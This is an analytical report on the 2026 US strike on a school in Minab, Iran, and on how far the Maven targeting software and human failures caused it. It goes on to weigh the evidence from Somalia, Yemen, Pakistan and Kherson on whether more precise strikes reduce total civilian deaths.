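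The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. A ban on battlefield management could extend well beyond fully autonomous weapons to some decision-support systems. Michael said the department was not using Claude for "war activities", although the military had reportedly used it in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

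Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

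## The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The building was on the target list as a military site.

US Central Command, which carried out the strike, began an inquiry in March but has not published the report. The fullest account of the inquiry's findings is a Bloomberg investigation from September, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Bloomberg spoke to officials directly involved in the inquiry, who asked not to be named and said they could not share everything they knew. Satellite images and the school's website support what the officials said about the building, but no comparable public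 evidence supports their account of what planners did, including the use of Maven and the lack of a civilian harm review.

### The death toll

Bloomberg gives a toll of more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In March the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of "a reported 168" dead, in OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). Iranian media have put the number at roughly 170, according to CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?*

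A later Iranian count put the dead at 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Three more children were missing and presumed dead. Adding them to the pupils gives 123 children, which may be where Bloomberg's figure comes from. According to Bloomberg, no American targeting error this century has killed more children. The higher totals date from the first days, when rescuers were still identifying remains, so the later count is probably more accurate. All these figures seem to come from Iranian officials and media, and the United States has not published its own.

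### An old record and a new wall

The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. American intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier, and nobody had corrected the record. According to Military Times, sources briefed on the inquiry's early findings told CNN that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Two people told the Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory or arms depot, so the exact label is uncertain.

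The building had visibly changed. According to Amnesty International, the wall separating the school from the compound went up between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg reviewed commercial satellite images and found that the walls and separate entrances appeared finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and social media accounts, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

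Anyone who compared the old entry with a recent photograph or searched for the place online would have had good reason to question the entry. Military experts quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said Central Command would have taken the site off its target list once someone identified it as a school. The school should then have gone onto the no-strike list.

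The collateral damage estimate should have been another chance to catch the error. Under the 2009 rules, the analyst had to use recent imagery and check whether the target had a civilian use. An analyst who followed those rules would have had an image that showed a football pitch. It isn't publicly known what rules applied in 2026, who made the estimate or which images they used.

### The analyst's note of 2019

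The inquiry officials said some American intelligence analysts had noticed the changes. Bloomberg had reported in June that one analyst detected them as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which planners use for targeting.

The note could have prevented the strike on the school if the two systems had shared data, or if recording the analyst's doubt had automatically suspended the target until someone resolved the doubt. Neither was the case, so planners in 2026 could open the main entry and see no sign that the analyst had questioned it seven years earlier.

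CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had also warned users that the target information was out of date, and that the users had ignored the warnings. If so, connecting the databases might not have been enough. The software would also have had to block the target until a named person had checked it.

### Maven and the opening attack

Planners entered the site into Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, with its old classification. Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing such lists and checking how each target served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, the officials said, much of this work took several minutes in Maven.

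Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence behind a target, though it is unclear why. A rule that stopped planners from nominating a target whose key record was too old would have held up the Minab site's nomination, as would a staff member assigned to check the age of each record.

There was little time for such checks. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said that this order shortened the time for settling the target list. Planners had a military reason for speed, as they hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But the Minab building was a fixed site that had been on file for years, and leaving one doubtful building until the second day would have done very little harm to the operation.

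People normally review planned targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti's sources. If they see something odd, they can send the target for computer analysis that compares old and new satellite images. The comparison most likely to reveal the new walls therefore depended on a reviewer already being suspicious. Nobody has said publicly whether a reviewer asked for it. Comparing images for every target would have removed that dependence, and is close to one of the four warning tools that Lewis and Ilachinski had proposed.

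### The missing harm review

The officials said no civilian harm specialist had reviewed the site. Such a review was not compulsory, though it had become routine. Hegseth's cuts had shrunk Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning and operations.

The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, but there is some reason to think it would have. Specialists who map the civilian environment depend less on the entry in the target file because they look for schools, clinics and housing themselves, and this school was easy to find.

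But restoring the old team would not have guaranteed a review. Ten specialists sharing 1,000 targets, at an hour per target, would each have needed 100 working hours. They would have had to choose which sites to study, and they might not have prioritized a building filed as part of a naval base. They would have had a better chance of reviewing it if they had worked through Central Command's standing target list in the years before the war.

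### The launch

A Tomahawk flies to a programmed position from a ship or submarine that may be hundreds of kilometres away, so its launch crew cannot see the target. An image taken that morning might have shown children in the yard, but someone would have had to look at it and have the power to call off the strike.

An attack at night would probably have spared the pupils even if nobody had discovered the mistake. The first strikes on Iran began at about 9.45 a.m. local time, and the missiles hit the school at about 11.22. Staff had decided to close the school about twenty minutes earlier, after hearing that Tehran was under attack, and were calling parents. Several of the adults who died had come to collect their children.

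By 1.47 p.m., Iranian news outlets were reporting a strike on a girls' school. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, concluded that American forces struck the area again after those reports, when they could have reconsidered what they were hitting. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

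### Whether AI was to blame

Many people immediately suspected that AI was involved. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether planners had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified the target.

Six days later, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed humans. They said the people who build target lists over many years had missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school, or had not entered that information in the database. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more material. That may be true of software told to look for schools, but the school stayed on the list even though planners had Maven.

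The inquiry officials gave Bloomberg a different emphasis in September, saying that some staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Palantir rejects any blame. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for finding weaknesses in the intelligence, and that nothing showed that its software was at fault.

These accounts are largely compatible. People created the wrong entry and left it uncorrected for years. Maven then included it in a list of recommended targets, and some of the staff who might have questioned it assumed the software had already checked it. Palantir may be right about its contract even if its customers misunderstood the product. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract's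 terms.

The accounts still differ on how much the reliance on Maven mattered. Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike and mostly described what would normally happen to such a target. The inquiry officials had seen more evidence, so their account deserves more weight on this point. But the officials may find it easier to criticise software and budget cuts than to criticise their colleagues, and Palantir has a commercial interest in defending Maven. The published report would help settle this if it included who opened the Minab file, what Maven showed them and what they did next.

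On the evidence so far, AI was at most a contributing cause. Nobody has shown that Maven's image recognition mistook a school for a barracks. Staff working by hand from the same database would have started with the same false entry, and the extra hours would have helped only if someone had used them to look at a recent photograph. The officials describe something closer to the form of automation bias in which people miss a danger because the machine gives no warning.

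Whichever account is right, the software does not change who must answer for the strike. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, told a panel in March that a commander would ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer", Military Times reported.

### Palantir's new tools

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They look for anything that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies.

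Some Central Command staff had thought they already had roughly this check. It could make a repeat of Minab less likely, but that claim rests on one unnamed person, and there are no figures for how many errors the tools miss. The tools also need contrary evidence. If an analyst's doubts are recorded in a system that Maven cannot read, as the 2019 note apparently was, the tools will probably find nothing wrong. Staff may also rely more heavily on a real error-checker than they did on the one they imagined.

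### The UN mission's findings

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed "the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks", as quoted by the Hindustan Times. The finding covers the Minab strike and another on the same day in Lamerd, where a weapon scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area and killed 22 people. The report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

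The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the deaths were not caused by a stray missile or an attack on something nearby. It also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the building was a military target. Verification is part of the duty to take precautions, which a state can breach without anyone committing a war crime.

The mission relied on recklessness to argue that this breach was a war crime. A planner is negligent if he fails to notice a risk he should have noticed, and reckless if he knows of a substantial risk and goes ahead anyway. The mission said the failure "went beyond negligence" and that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

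That is the hardest part of the finding to assess from public evidence, because the people involved seem to have known different things. The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed, but the planners in 2026 may never have seen the note. If they hadn't, their mistake looks more like negligence, however serious. If CNN is right that they ignored warnings about outdated information, the case for recklessness is much stronger.

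Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) called in March for the United States to investigate the attack as a war crime, because US forces appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. The organisation has also said that if Iran was using the neighbouring base for military purposes, it had put the pupils at unnecessary risk. Such a failing by Iran would not make the school a lawful target.

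### The American position and the unpublished report

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. On 7 March President Trump said Iran had carried it out, and he later suggested that Iran might have its own Tomahawks, though the United States is the only party to the war known to have them. In July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians", which does not address the UN mission's charge of recklessness. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

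Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a July CNN report. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, summarizes the same report in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), adding that the Pentagon had for months failed to begin the last phase. However, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months.

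In October, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing.

The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December. On 10 November Hegseth called the operations in Iran lawful, according to Outlook India's *Pete Hegseth Impeachment*. He was responding to an attempt to impeach him, partly on the ground that his cuts to civilian protection had led to the Minab strike. The inquiry officials made a weaker claim, that the cuts were one of several causes. The House voted 211 to 204 that day to send the charges to a committee, which effectively ended the attempt. Democrats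 have promised to investigate the Pentagon when they take control of Congress in January, according to NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026).

The House defence bill would also require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon maintains the investigation is still open.

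## Whether more precise strikes mean fewer civilian deaths overall

An air force that halves the civilian deaths from its average strike will still kill more civilians if it more than doubles the number of strikes. The total for a campaign is the product of two factors:

**total civilian deaths = number of strikes × harm per strike**

Harm per strike is the number of civilian deaths divided by the number of strikes in the same period. In a hypothetical example, an air force kills 50 civilians in 100 strikes, or 0.5 per strike, and better technology then cuts that rate by 40 per cent, to 0.3. At the new rate, 100 strikes would kill 30 civilians, 167 would kill about 50, and 250 would kill 75. Total deaths therefore rise if the number of strikes increases by more than two thirds. A 20 per cent cut in harm per strike would be offset by 25 per cent more strikes, and a 90 per cent cut by ten times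 as many.

The humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons is mostly about reducing civilian harm per strike. But technology that makes each strike safer can also make more strikes possible, so harm per strike may fall while the number of strikes rises. Average harm per strike can also be misleading. If a force adds hundreds of strikes on vehicles in empty desert, the average falls even though strikes in towns are no safer.

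### Somalia before and after Maven

The best before-and-after figures for an AI targeting system come from Somalia, where American forces received Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records to compare the two years on either side of that date. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes before Maven arrived and 153 afterwards, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79.

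The number of strikes therefore grew by a factor of 2.4, and civilian deaths per strike grew by a factor of 1.3, from 0.39 to 0.52. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the growth in strikes alone accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths.

The increase in harm per strike is much less certain. Airwars recorded civilians killed or injured in about one in seven strikes before Maven and more than one in five afterwards. These rates are based on only about nine harmful strikes before and a little over 30 after, and chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

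Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives Airwars' totals for Somalia over a longer period. Under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, 67 American actions killed at least 59 civilians. In Donald Trump's first term, 276 actions killed at least 134. Deaths per action fell by 45 per cent, but the number of actions quadrupled and total deaths more than doubled, much as in the invented example.

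These death counts depend on which reports the researchers accept. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for all years when it includes only incidents that the military has confirmed or that are reasonably well sourced. Shabibi's comparison has 104 deaths in just four years, so it seems to include weaker allegations. For 2019 alone, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists 63 air and drone strikes and between 0 and 29 civilians reported killed. The growth in strikes is much easier to confirm. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* cites the think tank New America, which counted 59 strikes under Bush and Obama together and 219 in Trump's first term.

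### Why the Somali figures cannot convict Maven

Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. According to Bot Mutiny, American forces also began to rely more on private contractors.

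Looser rules could increase both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. The rules and Maven applied to the same strikes, so comparing the two periods cannot separate their effects.

The timing suggests that the rules mattered more, at least at first. US Africa Command reported about 15 strikes in Somalia in 2016, 35 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. The number more than doubled in 2017, but Maven was present only for the last few weeks of that year, and its first users there disconnected it.

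Shabibi writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the Somali data support this. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and the Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". To test this claim, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms is still classified.

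### Two campaigns in Yemen

The American military fought the same enemy in Yemen twice within sixteen months, using much the same aircraft and guided weapons. Operation Poseidon Archer, under President Joe Biden, ran from January 2024 to January 2025 and included British aircraft. Operation Rough Rider, under President Donald Trump, lasted 53 days in the spring of 2025. The Yemen Data Project, which has recorded air raids in the country since 2015, found that the first campaign killed 21 civilians and the second at least 238.

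Comparing harm per strike requires counting both campaigns' strikes in the same way. One figure for the first campaign, 931, comes from a speech by Abdul-Malik al-Houthi, the leader of the group being bombed, according to Yemen Monitor's *Houthi Leader Claims 106 Killed, 314 Injured in US Airstrikes in 2024*. He spoke of "raids", which may mean individual bombs or passes by an aircraft. For the first campaign, the Yemen Data Project treats everything that hits one location within about an hour as a single strike. It counts 339 strikes in Rough Rider, which it says is more than in the whole of the first campaign.

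ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, also counted the strikes, and lists 774 air strike events across both campaigns. Yeni Yemen's *International Report* gives ACLED's figure for Rough Rider as 461, which leaves about 313 for Poseidon Archer. The table uses the same death tolls, 21 and 238, with each set of strike counts.

| Source of the strike counts | Strikes, 2024–25 | Strikes, spring 2025 | Deaths per 100 strikes, 2024–25 | Deaths per 100 strikes, spring 2025 | Growth in harm per strike |
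|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houthi leader, then Yemen Data Project | 931 | 339 | 2.3 | 70 | 31 times |
| Yemen Data Project for both | fewer than 339 | 339 | more than 6.2 | 70 | at most 11 times |
| ACLED for both | about 313 | 461 | 6.7 | 52 | 8 times |

The mismatched counts in the first row make the change look about three times as large as it was. Even so, harm per strike grew far more than the number of strikes did, the reverse of what happened in Somalia.

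Other death counts show a similar difference. The Costs of War Project at Brown University worked with Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni organisation whose staff visited several of the sites. The project attributes five civilian deaths to the Biden administration's strikes and 208 to Rough Rider. Even the Pentagon's incomplete count for Rough Rider is above 130.

### Targets and rules in Yemen

Neither weapon accuracy nor AI explains the difference. American weapons did not become several times less accurate in two months, and the campaign that killed far fewer civilians also used AI. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped to find rocket launchers in Yemen.

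The choice of targets changed a great deal between Poseidon Archer and Rough Rider. According to ACLED (2025), Poseidon Archer was meant to weaken Houthi military capabilities through planned strikes on fixed military assets and quicker strikes on mobile weapons. Rough Rider expressly aimed to eliminate the Houthi leadership and organisation, according to UCDP's *United Kingdom, United States of America*, an entry in a Swedish university's database of armed conflicts. Unlike missile launchers, which often stand in open country, leaders live and work in towns.

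DeCamp (2025), in *Israeli Airstrikes in Yemen Killed 15 Civilians in December*, reports that the Yemen Data Project recorded 13 American and British strikes in December 2024, none of which harmed civilians. Eight hit military targets, and the project could not identify the targets of the other five. In the first week of Rough Rider, by contrast, 21 of 38 strikes hit places that the project classed as civilian, according to *US Killed 25 Civilians in First Week of Renewed Bombing Campaign*. This classification shows that bombs were falling where civilians were likely to be, but it is not a legal finding, because a house can become a military objective if commanders use it as a headquarters.

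Deaths among fighters support this explanation. ACLED had recorded 34 deaths in all the earlier American and British attacks, or about one for every nine strikes. For Rough Rider it recorded 515 deaths (384 fighters and 131 civilians), or slightly more than one per strike. The average strike therefore killed about ten times as many people as before, most of them fighters. One would expect such an increase when an air force shifts from targeting equipment to targeting people.

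The attacks on the port at Ras Isa and the migrant detention centre in Saada account for up to 152 of the 238 civilian deaths. Without them, harm per strike would still have been about three to four times the earlier rate. The toll was already high almost a month before the port attack, when the first 38 strikes killed 25 civilians.

Allam's sources described looser rules, which may have contributed, but the rules of engagement for both campaigns are secret. The pace also rose from less than one strike a day to more than six, which left less time to study each target.

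An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism also linked civilian deaths to the rules for authorising strikes and the harm commanders may accept. According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, the journalists reviewed 884 operations from Airwars' data and found that air operations in the first months of Trump's second term killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant. ACLED's figures for Rough Rider show about one civilian killed for every three fighters. The ratios probably differ because Airwars collects reports of civilian harm, so its data leave out most strikes that killed only fighters. Such data are useful for studying why civilians die but not for calculating harm per strike.

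The same investigation found that night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, explained that a target is easier to find at home at night, when his children are there too. Better information about where a target sleeps can therefore increase civilian harm per strike.

### The near-certainty standard in Pakistan

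If rules and target choice matter this much, a stricter rule should reduce harm even when the weapons stay the same. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, and his co-authors Shyam Raman and Sarah Kreps tested this with data on American drone strikes in Pakistan. In 2022 they reported that civilian deaths per month and per strike fell sharply after the Obama administration introduced its near-certainty standard. The drones and missiles were much the same before and after, so better weapons are an unlikely explanation.

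The study shares a weakness with the Somali comparison, which is that other things changed in the same period. Reported civilian deaths in Pakistan had begun to fall before Obama announced the standard in May 2013. Crews and analysts had gained experience, and Pakistani objections had made each strike more damaging diplomatically. The deaths also occurred in tribal areas that few reporters could visit. But the finding fits the evidence from Afghanistan, where deaths per weapon fell under tighter directives.

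Requiring crews to be nearly certain that no civilians are present can reduce both the number of strikes and the average number of civilians killed in each, because crews will cancel or postpone some of the riskier attacks. In the count that Gross cites, American strikes in Pakistan had fallen far below their 2010 level by 2013. New technology does not by itself reduce the number of strikes.

Technology has made rules that protect civilians easier to follow. A drone can watch a house for many hours and wait to strike until the family inside has left, which a fighter jet short of fuel cannot do. But the extra time protects civilians only if a rule or a commander requires the crew to wait.

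Near certainty is also a judgement, and it can be wrong. In January 2015 an American strike on a compound near the Afghan border killed two hostages whom al-Qaeda had hidden inside, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign that civilians were present.

### Whether promised precision makes force more popular

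Precision could also increase the number of strikes by making voters more willing to support them. Survey experiments can test the effect on voters' support by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same military action.

Robert Johns and Graeme Davies ran four such experiments with representative samples in the United States and Britain, and published the results in 2019. Support for military action was consistently lower when the description gave a higher number of civilian deaths. The effect was moderate and appeared in both countries. A government that can credibly promise fewer civilian deaths should therefore gain some support.

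In a 2015 study for the US Army War College, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops. Drones keep soldiers out of danger and have a reputation for sparing civilians, and both matter to voters. An experiment therefore has to hold the danger to soldiers constant to isolate the effect of promised precision.

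In an experiment published in 2016, Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found that Americans became less supportive of drone strikes after reading claims by international bodies or human rights groups that the strikes broke international law. If promises of precision raise support and evidence of harm lowers it, undercounting civilian deaths helps preserve support for the strikes.

These experiments measure what people say about a hypothetical attack. Governments may not need much public support for small campaigns, and American strikes in Somalia multiplied with little public debate. Public opinion probably matters more for a long or costly war than for another drone strike in a country few voters follow.

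### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is an insurance term for the idea that people may take more risks when someone else will bear the losses. In a 2012 New York Times essay, Kreps and the philosopher John Kaag applied the idea to drones. If leaders can use force without losing soldiers or votes, they may use it more often and for less important aims, while people near the targets bear most of the danger.

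Moral hazard increases total civilian deaths only if precise or remote weapons lead governments to carry out strikes they would otherwise have forgone, and those extra strikes kill more civilians than the weapons save in other strikes. Evidence that strikes increased is not enough to show this, because the war may simply have become more intense.

Defenders of drones reply that guided strikes often replace more destructive attacks, so critics are wrong to compare them with peace. Daniel Byman, a specialist on terrorism at Georgetown University, argued in 2013 that drones kill fewer civilians than the other ways of attacking the same militants, such as raids by allied ground forces or bombing by crewed aircraft. Guided strikes can compare just as well with artillery. In Mogadishu, a guided missile aimed at an al-Shabaab mortar crew would probably have killed fewer people than the African Union's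 shelling did.

Whether more precise strikes reduce civilian deaths overall depends on how many of them replace attacks that would have killed more civilians. In another invented example, each guided strike kills 0.3 civilians on average, and each artillery attack on the same sort of target kills two. A campaign of 100 guided strikes kills 30 civilians. If 20 of the strikes replaced artillery attacks and the rest replaced nothing, they prevented 40 deaths, so the campaign reduced civilian deaths by ten. If only ten replaced artillery attacks, they prevented 20 deaths, so the campaign increased civilian deaths by ten. The campaign makes no net difference to civilian deaths when 15 per cent of its strikes replace artillery attacks.

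An attack in Yemen shows how hard it is to choose what to compare a drone strike with. In December 2009, American missiles carrying cluster munitions struck a Bedouin settlement at al-Ma'jalah, in the south of the country. Axadle cites a Yemeni parliamentary committee that found the attack killed 41 civilians and 14 al-Qaeda fighters. A drone with a small missile might well have spared most of the civilians, which supports Byman. But the committee also concluded that the main suspect moved about openly and that conventional law enforcement could have detected him. If the authorities could then have arrested him, a drone strike that killed even one bystander would have been worse than an arrest.

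Guided strikes often support artillery and ground assaults rather than replace them. In the battle for Raqqa in 2017, coalition aircraft dropped guided bombs while one US Marine battalion fired more than 30,000 artillery shells and local ground forces advanced through the city. Comparing a bomb with a shell does little to show whether the coalition would have attacked the city without air power, or attacked it in the same way.

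Some critics think the moral hazard argument would also count against body armour and field hospitals, which reduce losses for the side that has them and which nobody proposes to abolish. Supporters can answer that body armour does not move the danger to anyone else. Still, the best remedy may be to limit when governments can use force, for example by requiring a vote in parliament or a published standard, because giving up guided weapons would also make necessary strikes more dangerous to civilians.

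The Yemen campaigns fit the moral hazard theory poorly. American crews were at little risk in both, and losing a drone cost a similar amount. The technology that makes moral hazard possible was present throughout, but civilian deaths rose elevenfold only after a new administration chose different aims.

### Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson

The discussion above assumes that attackers would prefer not to kill civilians. In Kherson, a Ukrainian city across the Dnipro river from Russian positions, United Nations investigators found that attackers had used precise weapons to kill civilians deliberately.

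The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported in May 2025 that small Russian drones had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds in the city of Kherson and 16 nearby places since July 2024. The commission interviewed residents and analysed more than 300 videos, many of them from Russian Telegram channels. Operators watched their victims through the drones' cameras, then dropped explosives on them or flew the drones into them. They attacked people on foot, on bicycles and in cars. Some drones attacked ambulances, and some returned to strike people who had come to help the wounded.

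The commission concluded that the attacks were a coordinated policy and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians and did not cooperate with the inquiry. But the videos are unusually strong evidence of intent, because they show what the operator could see in the last seconds before impact.

A person controlled each of the Kherson drones throughout the attack, with a live picture and time to call it off. A force trying to spare civilians could use that control to abandon an attack when a child appeared. In Kherson it let operators pick out individual civilians, so better cameras and steadier control would increase harm per strike.

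In October 2025 the commission reported the same pattern along some 300 kilometres of the river, across three provinces. It found that Russian forces had also committed the crime against humanity of forcible transfer, because the attacks had driven thousands of people from their homes.
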